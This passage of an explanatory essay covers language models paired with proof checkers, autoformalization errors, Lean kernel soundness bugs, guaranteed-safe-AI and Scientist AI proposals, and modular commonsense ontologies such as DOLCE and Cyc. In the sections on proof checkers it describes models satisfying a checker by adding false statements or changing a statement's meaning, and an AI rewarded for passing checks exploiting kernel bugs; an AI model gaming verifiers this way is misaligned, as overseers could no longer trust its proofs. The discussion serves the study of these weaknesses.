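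Xin Quan and colleagues use the prover to both check and improve explanations. In their 2024 system, a language model explains why one sentence follows from another, and the proof assistant Isabelle tries to use the explanation to prove that it does. If the proof fails, the model is given the failed step and revises the explanation. With GPT-4, the share of explanations that passed rose from 36% to 84% on everyday sentences. On two sets of science questions, it rose from 12% to 55% and from 2% to 37%. In 2025 the group published a successor that aimed to reduce errors in the translation into formal logic.

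These are large gains, but passing means only that Isabelle found a proof. A model can repair a failed proof by adding the missing fact or by adding a false statement that also completes the proof. Any system that revises until the checker accepts has this weakness.

### What Amazon's 99% measures

Amazon sells a version of this approach called Automated Reasoning checks. A company uploads a document such as a refund policy, and a language model turns it into rules that the company can read, edit and test. When a chatbot answers a customer, the system translates the answer and tests it against the rules.

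Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is the vendor's own best-case figure. A November 2025 paper by Amazon researchers gives a clearer figure of more than 99% soundness, meaning that the system very rarely declares a statement valid when it isn't. The system achieves this by translating each statement several times and checking whether the translations are logically equivalent.

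Soundness doesn't measure how often the system fails to confirm a correct answer, so a very cautious system can score well by confirming little. Repeating the translation works best against random slips. If the model reads "unless" the same way every time, all the translations will agree on rule 2a, even if that reading is wrong. Finally, the check compares an answer with the company's rules, so a chatbot that correctly repeats an outdated policy passes.

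### How often do translations go wrong?

Most studies of this question use mathematics and Lean. A Lean statement compiles if its grammar and types are in order. Whether it is faithful to the original is a separate matter. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) asks whether it correctly represents the original's objects, assumptions and relationships, regardless of whether it is true or anyone has proved it. (This is a different sense of the word from the faithfulness of a reason.)

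Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, gave language models 227 statements from university textbooks to translate into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two other language-model graders, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10. For the two newest models they had only GPT-5.2 as a grader:

| System | Compiled | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
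| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting tool | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Error messages raised GPT-5.2's number of accepted translations from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled and still failed the graders rose from 9 to 76, because the model can remove an error by changing what the statement means. Zhang and colleagues also found that when GPT-5.2 had error messages, the graders accepted 82.9% of the translations that took one or two steps, but only 11.5% of those that took 19 or more.

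Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed for the version with every tool. A majority confirmed 54 of them as mistakes. One of the 54 concerned a textbook statement that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation looks right:

```
if A and B are in G, then A·B is in G
if A is in G, then A⁻¹ is in G
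therefore 1 is in G
```

In Lean's mathematical library, however, the "inverse" of a matrix that can't be inverted is defined as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false even though the textbook's is true. One of the three reviewers gave the translation 10 out of 10, so reading a formula isn't always enough to catch a mistranslation.

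Translations that are too easy to prove cause more trouble than false ones, which can't be proved. In another of the confirmed mistakes, a condition meant to apply to every loop in a region left out the loop, so it was always satisfied. Other systems in the study produced statements that were true regardless of what the textbook claimed.

The newest models do much better. In a further review, two language models examined the 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that the grader had rejected, and classified only 4 as real mistakes. They attributed the rest to the grader or to defective textbook statements. Some of the evidence against the grader doesn't depend on judgement, because Lean proved the equivalence of nine pairs of translations that the grader had scored differently. However, nobody reviewed the translations that the grader accepted, Opus 5.5 helped to review its own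 work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

Older figures are therefore a poor guide to current models. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, FormalMATH, in which 60.7% of the Lean statements that compiled failed a check of their meaning. Because textbook mathematics is unusually precise, a shop can't infer from a low error rate there how often a model will misread its refund policy.

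### 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is the strongest case for combining language models with checkers, because mathematicians largely agree on the axioms and many famous problems already have an exact statement. Programs have become very good at finding proofs once the statement is fixed. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks* reports Mistral's claim that its free model solves 587 of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

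*Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) describes OpenAI's attempts at ten research problems and notes that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". That summer, OpenAI announced ten more results. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people and the model wrote up the arguments together, and the model then formalized each one in Lean.

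On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results were formalized. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could contain errors.

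The warning proved justified the next day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the three came from a group without Lean proofs. Proof checkers catch sign errors, but three manuscripts are too few to estimate how much safer the formalized results are.

A Lean proof doesn't make a paper readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found one of OpenAI's papers so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean proof also doesn't establish how the result was produced. OpenAI said that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the MIT mathematician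 Andrew Sutherland considers this unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

People can also overestimate what a Lean proof establishes about the paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that *x³ − x² − x + 1* is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorization *(x − 1)(x + 1)²* and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the product is −1 and the original expression is 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, *(x − 1)²(x + 1)*. A student who saw only that the Lean code compiled could conclude that the bad proof was correct.

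They found the same kind of mismatch in a famous result. In September OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. The release included a paper and Lean code. At one point the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order *m* using another function's derivatives up to order *m* + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order *m* + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the paper and the Lean code prove different bounds by different methods.

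Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code can't confirm that the paper's proof is correct, though they don't claim the paper is wrong. OpenAI replied, in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That would be harmless for anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper still has to check it by hand.

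Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text, because doing so is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. This rules out a perfect translator but leaves open how often a good one makes mistakes on ordinary papers.

OpenAI has withheld a third kind of result. In late October it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five physicists has the 1,147-page proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Until then, nobody else can check any of it.

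### What a Lean check leaves to people

If Lean's checker accepts a proof and has no relevant bug, the final statement follows from the definitions and axioms. As with XΛ, people still have to judge the axioms and confirm that the statement is the one they meant. In Lean this includes reading the definitions, as the zero matrix showed, and looking for the keyword *sorry*, which makes Lean treat an unproved step as proved.

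Checking the statement of a theorem can be much less work than reading its proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second would take more than six months without sleep. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the result. People had written a short formal definition of the hypothesis for Lean's library years earlier. A reader can compare that definition with a textbook in minutes and rely on the checker for the proof.

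### Can the checker be fooled?

Lean's proof checker is called its kernel. In one week of July 2026, developers fixed two soundness bugs, which are bugs that let a kernel accept a false statement.

Patrick Hulin found the first with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the notes Lean (2026) published on 22 July, a malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. The recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs, comparator, was not affected.

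The second bug was more serious and worked even against comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it contained no *sorry*. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after his report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

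One defence is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. That would have stopped the Collatz proof, because the independent checker nanoda didn't have the same bug. But nanoda had a different bug, and Lean (2026) acknowledges that Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both. Independent checkers protect well against accidental errors, but less well against an author who searches for a bug in each checker.

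Errors also occur outside the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof as correct. The fault was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, which the company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. In April, *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes, 2026) had described tests of a ZIP archive program whose developers had proved parts of it correct in Lean. The tests found no errors in the proven parts, but a 156-byte file could trigger a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, and another file could disable the archive reader, whose handling of file sizes nobody had specified.

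None of this gives much reason to doubt a proof written in good faith, because a mathematician is very unlikely to trigger an obscure kernel bug by accident. The risk is greater when the proof comes from an AI system whose training rewards it for passing the check, because exploiting a bug earns the same reward as a real proof. In 2026, language models helped people find several such bugs.

### Proposals for provably safe AI

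In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose using checkable reasoning to control powerful AI systems. Their scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that, if the world model is right, the system's behaviour meets the specification. Ideally the certificate is a proof that a simple program can check. As with a theorem prover, people wouldn't have to trust the AI system itself, only the checker, the specification and the world model.

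Yoshua Bengio, who contributed to that proposal, published another with colleagues in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. It would form theories that explain its data and use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It could serve as a guardrail for another AI system by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. Like the earlier proposal, this one depends on explicit theories that people can examine, but it offers probabilities instead of proofs.

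Both ideas have funding. The British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build Scientist AI. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated that either approach can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose AI system in the real world.

Critics such as Andrew Dickson object that nobody can prove the world model correct. Suppose an AI system designs a new pesticide and proves that it won't harm people. The proof needs premises about what the chemical does in the human body. Those premises come from experiments, which may have missed an effect that takes twenty years to appear. A checker will accept the proof anyway, as it accepted the proof of Ann's refusal when the bank had another woman's credit report.

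Defenders of the approach reply that the world model can include several rival theories, and the verifier can require the plan to be safe under all of them. Operators can also monitor events and switch to a simpler, safer system when those events contradict the model. These measures help against uncertainties that the model's developers anticipated, but they help less with the pesticide, whose harm might appear only after millions of people had eaten it.

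The objection is weaker in narrow, well-understood domains. An engineer can write a good model of a railway junction and prove that the signals never send two trains onto the same track. The gap between model and reality is even smaller for proofs about software, although the ZIP archives show that it doesn't vanish. For a general-purpose system, people would also have to express "serious harm" in a formal language. They would have no textbook definition to check it against, and the stakes would be far higher.

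## How are large commonsense theories assembled from smaller ones?

A world model for the pesticide would need axioms about chemicals, bodies, food and time. A long list of such axioms is hard to check, as the amputated finger in SNOMED CT showed. Many builders therefore write small theories, called modules, and join them.

A specialist in time can check a module about time without reading the axioms about chemicals, and another project can reuse the module. An explanation can also cite the module, so a reader who doubts the conclusion knows which axioms to check.

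The method comes from mathematics. In *Little Theories* (1992), Farmer, Guttman and Thayer argued for developing different parts of mathematics in different theories and linking them, and their proof system, IMPS, supports this. The *Little Theories* chapter of the IMPS manual (2000) contrasts the method with the "big theory" approach, in which all reasoning takes place in one theory, such as set theory, that is powerful enough to describe every object of interest.

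### Proving a theorem once

Theory morphisms link little theories. A theory morphism translates the expressions of one theory into those of another so that every theorem of the first becomes a theorem of the second.

Farmer (2026), in *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*, gives the example of monoids. A monoid has an operation, written ·, for which grouping doesn't matter, and an identity element *e* that leaves everything unchanged, so that *x · e = e · x = x*. It can have only one identity element. If *f* were another, then *e = e · f = f*. Numbers form a monoid in two ways, so there are two morphisms from the theory of monoids to the theory of real numbers:

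| Monoids | Numbers under addition | Numbers under multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| *x · y* | *x + y* | *x × y* |
| *e* | 0 | 1 |
| *e = e · f = f* | 0 = 0 + *f* = *f* | 1 = 1 × *f* = *f* |

The morphism turns the general proof into a proof that 0 is the only number that changes nothing when added, so nobody has to prove this separately.

A theory has infinitely many theorems, but only its axioms need to be checked. *An Infrastructure for Intertheory Reasoning* (Farmer, 2000) states a theorem that a translation is a morphism if it maps every axiom of the first theory to a theorem of the second. The reason is easy to see in a logic like XΛ. *Realms* (2014) notes that when propositions are types, an axiom is a constant with a type, and a theorem is a definition whose body is the proof. A morphism supplies a term for each axiom's constant. Replacing the constants in an old proof with those terms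 gives the new proof.

A morphism may need updating when someone adds a definition to its source theory. If someone adds *square(x) = x · x* to the theory of monoids, for example, the morphism to addition has no translation for *square* until someone provides one. Farmer considers three remedies. The system can write out *x + x* each time, create a matching definition among the numbers (where the "square" of 5 is 10, so "double" would be a better name), or leave the choice to the user. His experience with IMPS suggested combining them.

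### A lamp in a box

Morphisms can also show where two modules overlap. A colimit is the theory that results from joining several theories and identifying the parts that their authors declare to be shared. (In mathematics the word applies to more than theories. Kutz, Mossakowski and Lücke, in *Carnap, Goguen, and the Hyperontologies*, quote the computer scientist Joseph Goguen, who described it as the way to connect a system of "widgets" into a "super-widget".)

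Here are two small modules, written in the style of XΛ:

```
CONTAINERS
  Thing, Spot, Time      :  Collection
  LiesIn        :  Thing → Spot → Time → Collection
  Inside        :  Thing → Thing → Time → Collection
  Closed        :  Thing → Time → Time → Collection
  stays         :  [y:Thing] [b:Thing] [t:Time] [u:Time]
                   (Inside y b t) → (Closed b t u) → (Inside y b u)
  shares_place  :  [y:Thing] [b:Thing] [s:Spot] [t:Time]
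                   (Inside y b t) → (LiesIn b s t) → (LiesIn y s t)

MOTION
  Thing, Position, Time  :  Collection
  IsAt          :  Thing → Position → Time → Collection
  Move          :  Thing → Position → Time → Time → Collection
  arrives       :  [x:Thing] [p:Position] [t:Time] [u:Time]
                   (Move x p t u) → (IsAt x p u)
```

*(Closed b t u)* means *b* stays closed from time *t* to time *u*. *(Move x p t u)* means someone moves *x* to *p* from time *t* to time *u*. The axiom *stays* means that whatever is inside a closed thing remains inside it. The axiom *shares_place* means that whatever is inside a thing is where that thing is. The axiom *arrives* means that a thing someone has moved is where they moved it. A realistic theory of containers, such as the one by Ernest Davis and colleagues, needs many more axioms.

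The authors of the modules used different names for places. To join the modules, we write a third theory, PLACE, with only the shared vocabulary, and a morphism from it to each module:

| PLACE | In CONTAINERS | In MOTION |
|---|---|---|
| *Thing* | *Thing* | *Thing* |
| *Time* | *Time* | *Time* |
| *Place* | *Spot* | *Position* |
| *At* | *LiesIn* | *IsAt* |

We have to declare every match, even those in the first two rows, because two authors can use the same name for different things. The colimit then contains everything from both modules, with *Spot* and *Position* merged into *Place*, and *LiesIn* and *IsAt* merged into *At*.

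Now suppose that a shop packs Leo's lamp in a box at noon. The box stays closed until two o'clock, and in that time a driver takes it to Leo's flat:

```
packed    :  (Inside lamp box noon)
sealed    :  (Closed box noon two)
delivery  :  (Move box flat noon two)
```

From the facts that we can state in CONTAINERS, it follows that the lamp is still in the box at two, but not where the box is. From those we can state in MOTION, it follows that the box is at the flat, but that module has no word for being inside something. In the joined theory we can combine the two results:

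```
still_in  =  (stays lamp box noon two packed sealed)              :  (Inside lamp box two)
box_there =  (arrives box flat noon two delivery)                 :  (At box flat two)

(shares_place lamp box flat two still_in box_there)               :  (At lamp flat two)
```

The lamp is at the flat at two. The same steps work for any thing *y*, closed box *b*, place *p* and times *t* and *u*, which gives the general law that moving a closed box moves its contents:

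```
[y][b][p][t][u]  (Inside y b t) → (Closed b t u) → (Move b p t u) → (At y p u)
```

### Which module does each step come from?

If the system keeps the name of the module with each axiom, the explanation shows where every step came from:

```
(CONTAINERS.shares_place lamp box flat two
    (CONTAINERS.stays lamp box noon two packed sealed)
    (MOTION.arrives box flat noon two delivery))
```

Farmer proposed storing each theorem with the name of its theory and a justification, and according to Baclawski, BMOS keeps similar records. These records help trace a wrong conclusion to the axiom that caused it. Suppose Leo opens the box and finds it empty, because it had a hole in the bottom. The faulty axiom is *stays*, since a closed lid doesn't keep a lamp in a box with a hole. MOTION is not at fault, because the driver did move the box to the flat. Whoever wrote CONTAINERS can repair the axiom,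 and a program can search the stored explanations for *stays* to find every other conclusion that depended on it.

However, this explanation omits the assumption that spots and positions are the same. The axiom *shares_place* came from a module about spots, and *box_there* came from a module about positions. The checker accepts one as an argument of the other only because we declared that spots and positions match. Neither module contains this assumption, and no part of the term represents it, so a complete explanation must also cite the table of matches.

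We could instead keep *Spot* and *Position* separate and add an axiom that leads from one to the other:

```
region  :  Position → Spot
bridge  :  [x:Thing] [p:Position] [t:Time] (IsAt x p t) → (LiesIn x (region p) t)
```

Every explanation that crosses from MOTION to CONTAINERS would then have to include *bridge*, so a reader could question it. The explanations would be longer, but I think this is better whenever the match is open to doubt.

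Kent (2018), in *The Institutional Approach*, divides the joining of ontologies into alignment, which is creative work for people, and closure, which a program can do automatically. During Grüninger's 2019 talk, Mark Underwood gave an example of how hard alignment can be (Ontolog Forum). An international standard covers parts of car engineering, but connecting it to the everyday question "is the car still running?" takes extra work. Someone who asks this might want to know whether the engine is on, or whether a fifteen-year-old car still works.

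### What joining guarantees

A colimit comes with a morphism from each module, so every proof in a module is still a proof in the joined theory after renaming and doesn't need to be checked again.

The joined theory also contains nothing beyond the modules and the declared matches. More precisely, if we can translate both modules into another theory, and the two translations agree on PLACE, then exactly one translation of the joined theory into that other theory agrees with both. Joining the modules can't add an axiom such as "every box is heavy", because that axiom fails in some theories of containers and motion.

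The first guarantee depends on monotonic logic. If CONTAINERS had a default rule, such as "things in a bag usually stay dry", another module could supply an exception, and conclusions drawn from the default would no longer follow once the modules were joined.

Even in monotonic logic, joining two consistent theories doesn't always produce a consistent one. Farmer proves that if there is a morphism from one theory to another and the second is consistent, so is the first. If the joined theory is consistent, each module must therefore be consistent as well, since any contradiction in a module would carry over. But the reverse doesn't hold, and one sensible axiom is enough to show this. Suppose the author of MOTION adds that two different things can't be in the same position at the same time:

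```
exclusive  :  [x:Thing] [y:Thing] [p:Position] [t:Time]
              (IsAt x p t) → (IsAt y p t) → (Equal x y)
```

Suppose also that the author of CONTAINERS includes a small inventory as a test case. The lamp is in the box at noon, the box is in the shop at noon, and the lamp and the box are not the same thing:

```
packed    :  (Inside lamp box noon)
in_shop   :  (LiesIn box shop noon)
distinct  :  (Equal lamp box) → ⊥
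```

Each module is still consistent. The axioms of MOTION are true in a world where everything has its own position, and those of CONTAINERS are true in a world where both the lamp and the box are in the shop. But when we join them, a contradiction follows in three steps:

```
lamp_there =  (shares_place lamp box shop noon packed in_shop)     :  (At lamp shop noon)
same_thing =  (exclusive lamp box shop noon lamp_there in_shop)    :  (Equal lamp box)

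(distinct same_thing)                                              :  ⊥
```

The term names every axiom involved, so the authors can find the problem quickly. In CONTAINERS, a spot is a region such as a shop, with room for many things, while in MOTION a position is now the exact space that a thing fills. Both definitions are fine, but declaring spots and positions the same was a mistake. Using *bridge* would have avoided it, because two different positions can belong to the same region.

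### Why an extension should be conservative

A larger theory extends a smaller one conservatively if it adds no new theorems in the smaller theory's own vocabulary. In symbols, let *T′* contain all the vocabulary and axioms of *T*. Then *T′* is a conservative extension of *T* if

```
for every sentence A in the vocabulary of T:
    if A is a theorem of T′, then A is already a theorem of T
```

A conservative extension of a consistent theory is consistent. An inconsistent extension would prove every sentence in the old vocabulary, including some that the original theory doesn't prove, so it wouldn't be conservative.

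Conservativity also protects a module's existing users. If a new module about motion extends CONTAINERS conservatively, any question about containers alone has the same answer as before, and citing only CONTAINERS is enough to explain that answer.

Without *exclusive*, the axioms of the joined theory extend those of CONTAINERS conservatively. Any world in which the axioms of CONTAINERS are true can be one where nobody ever moves anything. The axiom *arrives* is then true as well, because it has no cases to cover. So MOTION can't rule out any arrangement of containers, and it can't add a theorem in the vocabulary of CONTAINERS. The law about moving a closed box is new, but it mentions moving, which isn't in that vocabulary.

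With *exclusive*, the extension is no longer conservative, even without the inventory. Anything inside a thing that has a place must share that place, so by *exclusive* it must be the same thing. Therefore, nothing that has a place contains anything else. This claim is purely about containers, but it doesn't follow from CONTAINERS alone.

A consistency test would not have caught this error before the inventory arrived, because the joined axioms are consistent as long as every container is empty. The contradiction appears as soon as a box contains a lamp.

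Builders want some additions to be non-conservative. The shop records deliveries because the driver's delivery implies that the box is at the flat, which is new information in the old vocabulary. But a definition, or a module about another subject, should usually be conservative, so an unexpected conclusion in the old vocabulary is a reason to look for a bad axiom or a bad match.

No program can decide in every case whether an extension is conservative. Even a program that is allowed to run forever on non-conservative extensions can't confirm all the conservative ones. Builders therefore rely on patterns that are always conservative, such as defining a new word in terms of old ones. Farmer describes a looser pattern, which he calls a profile, that introduces new names for things with a stated property after one has proved that such things exist.

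### Building a world for DOLCE

The largest demonstration of these ideas on a real ontology uses DOLCE, a foundational ontology developed in Trento. A foundational ontology covers very general notions that many domains share. DOLCE has a few hundred axioms about parts and wholes, objects and processes, qualities, and how some things depend on others.

You can prove that a theory is consistent by describing a model, a possible world in which all its axioms are true. Programs called model finders search for models automatically. Kutz, Lücke and Mossakowski, in *Modular Construction of Models*, tried several of them on two small parts of DOLCE, one about parts and wholes and the other about constitution, the relation between a statue and its clay. Two finders, Darwin and Paradox, quickly found models with a single atom, meaning a thing without smaller parts. Both ran for two days and stopped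 with error messages when searching for a model of the axioms about parts with four atoms. Another finder found one in five to ten minutes, but on the axioms about constitution it used about 14.8 gigabytes of memory just to prepare the problem.

Even four atoms give 15 objects, because the theory requires any two objects to have a sum. For each of the 225 ordered pairs, the finder must determine whether the first object is part of the second. There are 2²²⁵ possible combinations of answers, a number with 68 digits. Good finders rule out most of these without trying them, but the number of combinations grows extremely fast with each new atom.

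*A Modular Consistency Proof for DOLCE* (Kutz and Mossakowski, 2011) reports that several weeks of computation failed to find a model of the whole ontology. A model is easy to find if most categories are left empty, but DOLCE's designers don't accept such models as proper. Someone using DOLCE for a hospital needs to know that its axioms allow patients and operations to exist.

So they built a model in stages. They began with a model of time intervals and their parts, which a model finder could supply. Each later stage added a category or a relation, and they had to prove that every model of the earlier axioms could be extended to satisfy the new ones. This is a slightly stronger form of conservative extension, defined by models instead of theorems. Where two partial models met, they also had to check that the models matched on everything they shared. The final plan had 38 units, made up of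 the model of time and 37 others that each required a proof of conservativity. A program called Hets automatically checked all 18 places where partial models met.

Their first plan followed DOLCE's own division into subtheories, which worked for most of the subtheories but failed on the axioms about dependence. In DOLCE, a mental object, such as a belief, depends on a physical agent, such as a person, who must be present whenever the belief is. Axioms like this connect distant branches of the taxonomy, so one can't build a branch and add its dependencies later. They had to start again from the most specific categories and work upward.

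They also had to make some of the axioms stronger, because each stage could use only what the axioms guaranteed about the earlier stages, not how those stages were built. So they required certain categories to contain an "eternal object", which is present at all times. If there is an eternal person, a new belief can depend on that person, and the proof works. A world that satisfies the stronger axioms also satisfies the original ones, so DOLCE itself is consistent.

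Because the stages are independent, someone can replace the model of societies with a richer one without redoing the rest. The work also exposed an oddity that a search for one big model would probably have missed. DOLCE requires any two processes to have a sum, and it divides processes into events and statives (roughly, things that happen and states that continue). The sum of a goal in a football match and a spectator's sitting through the match must therefore be an event or a stative, though there is no good reason to choose either. DOLCE has an extra category for such mixed sums of objects, but not of processes.

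This is strong evidence that modular methods can settle questions that automatic search can't. Kutz and Mossakowski say the main difficulty was designing the decomposition, which people had to do. They left SUMO, a larger ontology with several thousand axioms, for future work. Automated provers had already found contradictions in it, and its developers corrected them. A consistency proof shows only that the axioms could all be true together, not that they are true of the actual world.

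### Grüninger's ontologies for physical tasks

Grüninger's group in Toronto is building its modules about physical objects for a challenge, the Physical Turing Test. Its questions require a machine to combine perception, reasoning and action, whereas Alan Turing's original test is based on conversation. The University of Toronto describes two tracks. In the construction track, a system receives spoken or written instructions and images for building something like a tent or modular furniture. The exploration track involves experiments in building, changing and interacting with complex structures.

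The construction track's long-term aim is a system that can answer questions about what could happen while someone follows the instructions. For a bookcase, one might ask whether the back panel will still fit after the top shelf is on, or whether a 40-millimetre screw will come out the other side of an 18-millimetre board. Gary Berg-Cross remarked in the chat during Grüninger's talk that many existing ontologies might include such objects but lack the meaning needed to model these situations.

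Grüninger's answer is a set of ontologies called PRAxIS, for Perception, Reasoning, and Action across Intelligent Systems. There are six, all written in Common Logic, an international standard for exchanging logical statements between programs:

| Ontology | Subject | What was public by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SoPhOs | Solid physical objects | Related papers on the physical world |
| Occupy | The places that objects occupy | A related journal article on ontologies of location |
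| PSL | Processes | An international standard since 2005 |
| ProSPerO | Processes that involve solid objects | Apparently no paper under this name |
| OVid | What images and video show | Apparently no paper under this name |
| FOUnt | Units of measure | A journal article in *Applied Ontology* |

The questions about the bookcase show why the group needs several modules. Answering the one about the screw requires theories of solid objects, places, units and the process of screwing something in. If the instructions give the length only in a picture, the system also needs a theory of images.

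The Process Specification Language (PSL) is modular. Its core covers only activities, their occurrences, points in time, and objects. Extensions add vocabulary for particular kinds of process. A program that needs only the order of events can do without the extensions.

The group also maintains COLORE, an open repository for testing ways to evaluate and combine ontologies. By the group's count, it holds 2,580 first-order ontologies, grouped into hierarchies whose members share a vocabulary but have different axioms. One theory of time might have an axiom that there is always another moment between any two moments, while another has an axiom that time advances in steps. A builder can choose the one that suits the task. The count is a poor measure of how much of everyday life COLORE covers, because variants of one theory add as much to it as theories of different subjects.

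### An upper ontology without a single tree

An upper ontology is supposed to provide the most general concepts, such as time, process and space, for all other ontologies to build on. Most have a taxonomy at the centre, with a category such as "thing" at the top and more specific ones below. Someone who builds a hospital ontology on top of one has to fit patients and operations into its taxonomy, and so accept its assumptions about what exists.

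Kutz and colleagues doubt that any one such account could suit every purpose. They observe that attempts at universal solutions, including Cyc and the foundational ontologies that followed it, partly succeeded but were far from universally applicable. Cyc itself divides its knowledge into smaller contexts called microtheories.

Grüninger's group designed its upper ontology, TUpper, using what it calls the "sideways" approach. TUpper is a union of generic modules, each about one subject, such as time or space, and some come from existing international standards. Someone who disagrees with its theory of time can in principle replace that module and keep the others. But the replacement needs checking because, as the lamp and box examples show, a module that is consistent by itself may be inconsistent with the others.

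*Foundational ontologies in action* describes seven foundational ontologies, including TUpper and DOLCE, whose developers accepted an invitation to model a shared set of cases. The comparison shows how each ontology would represent a case, but not whether a program can use that representation to put up a tent. The group behind TUpper has also proposed it as a part of ISO 21838, the international standard for top-level ontologies. The part of the standard that covers DOLCE uses the group's earlier work on checking DOLCE and dividing it into modules.

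### How much of PRAxIS exists?

By 2026, PSL and FOUnt were the best documented of the six PRAxIS ontologies. PSL became a standard 14 years before Grüninger's talk, so it shows what his group can build but not what the new project has added. FOUnt is newer, and its journal article connects units of measure to the physical world. The University of Toronto's overview does not name the other four (SoPhOs, Occupy, ProSPerO and OVid), although the group's papers on location and physical objects cover some of the same subjects and may contain parts of these ontologies.

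The project's two main objectives are to design the ontologies and to integrate them so that a program can reason about how objects change and interact. There appears to be no published result for the second objective, and there seems to be no public test in which a program used the six ontologies together to answer questions about a tent, a bookcase or any other object.

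## What has limited large commonsense theories in practice?

Some large theories, unlike the PRAxIS ontologies, have been used for decades, and researchers have measured a few of them. The largest is Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas as a project meant to take about ten years. He later continued it at his own company, Cycorp, and the work was still under way when he died in August 2023. A month earlier, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus had finished a paper that explains how Cyc works and what it lacks.

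### Why the barn has a roof

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cycorp's staff read random passages of ordinary text and noted where the writer relied on something every reader knows. For example, if someone leads a horse into a barn while "its head" is still wet, the head is the horse's, but if "its roof" is still wet, the roof is the barn's. An ontologist who compares the two sentences can write down that horses have heads, that barns have roofs and that barns don't have heads. She then makes each statement as general as she can while keeping it true by default, such as "animals have heads", and adds related facts, such as that a horse keeps the same head all its life.

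A good generalisation can replace a large number of separate rules. Cyc would need on the order of a hundred million rules to distinguish 10,000 kinds of living things pair by pair. Cycorp instead gave it the biological classification and a single rule to assume that two groups share no members unless one contains the other.

Even with such shortcuts, the knowledge base took four decades and 2,000 person-years to build. It contains tens of millions of assertions, and people checked each one by hand. Twenty million assertions would mean 10,000 per person-year, or about 40 every working day, so people can't have spent more than a few minutes on most of them. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally produced less in total, because their work became less coherent. In a 2025 essay, Yuxi Liu puts the total cost at about $200 million.

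### Are there any Jedi?

A knowledge base of this size can't be consistent as a whole. Jedi exist in *Star Wars* but not in the real world, and who is king of Sweden depends on the year. Cyc therefore puts every assertion in a context, which Cycorp calls a microtheory. Two contexts can contradict each other without harm, because the program doesn't combine them unless a rule permits it. Contexts also keep assertions short, because an assertion in the context for 2023 doesn't need to include the year.

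It is difficult to know when to combine contexts. If P is true in one context and "P implies Q" is true in another, Cyc needs further rules to determine in which contexts it may conclude Q. About 10,000 contexts have their own names, and whoever adds an axiom has to decide where it belongs.

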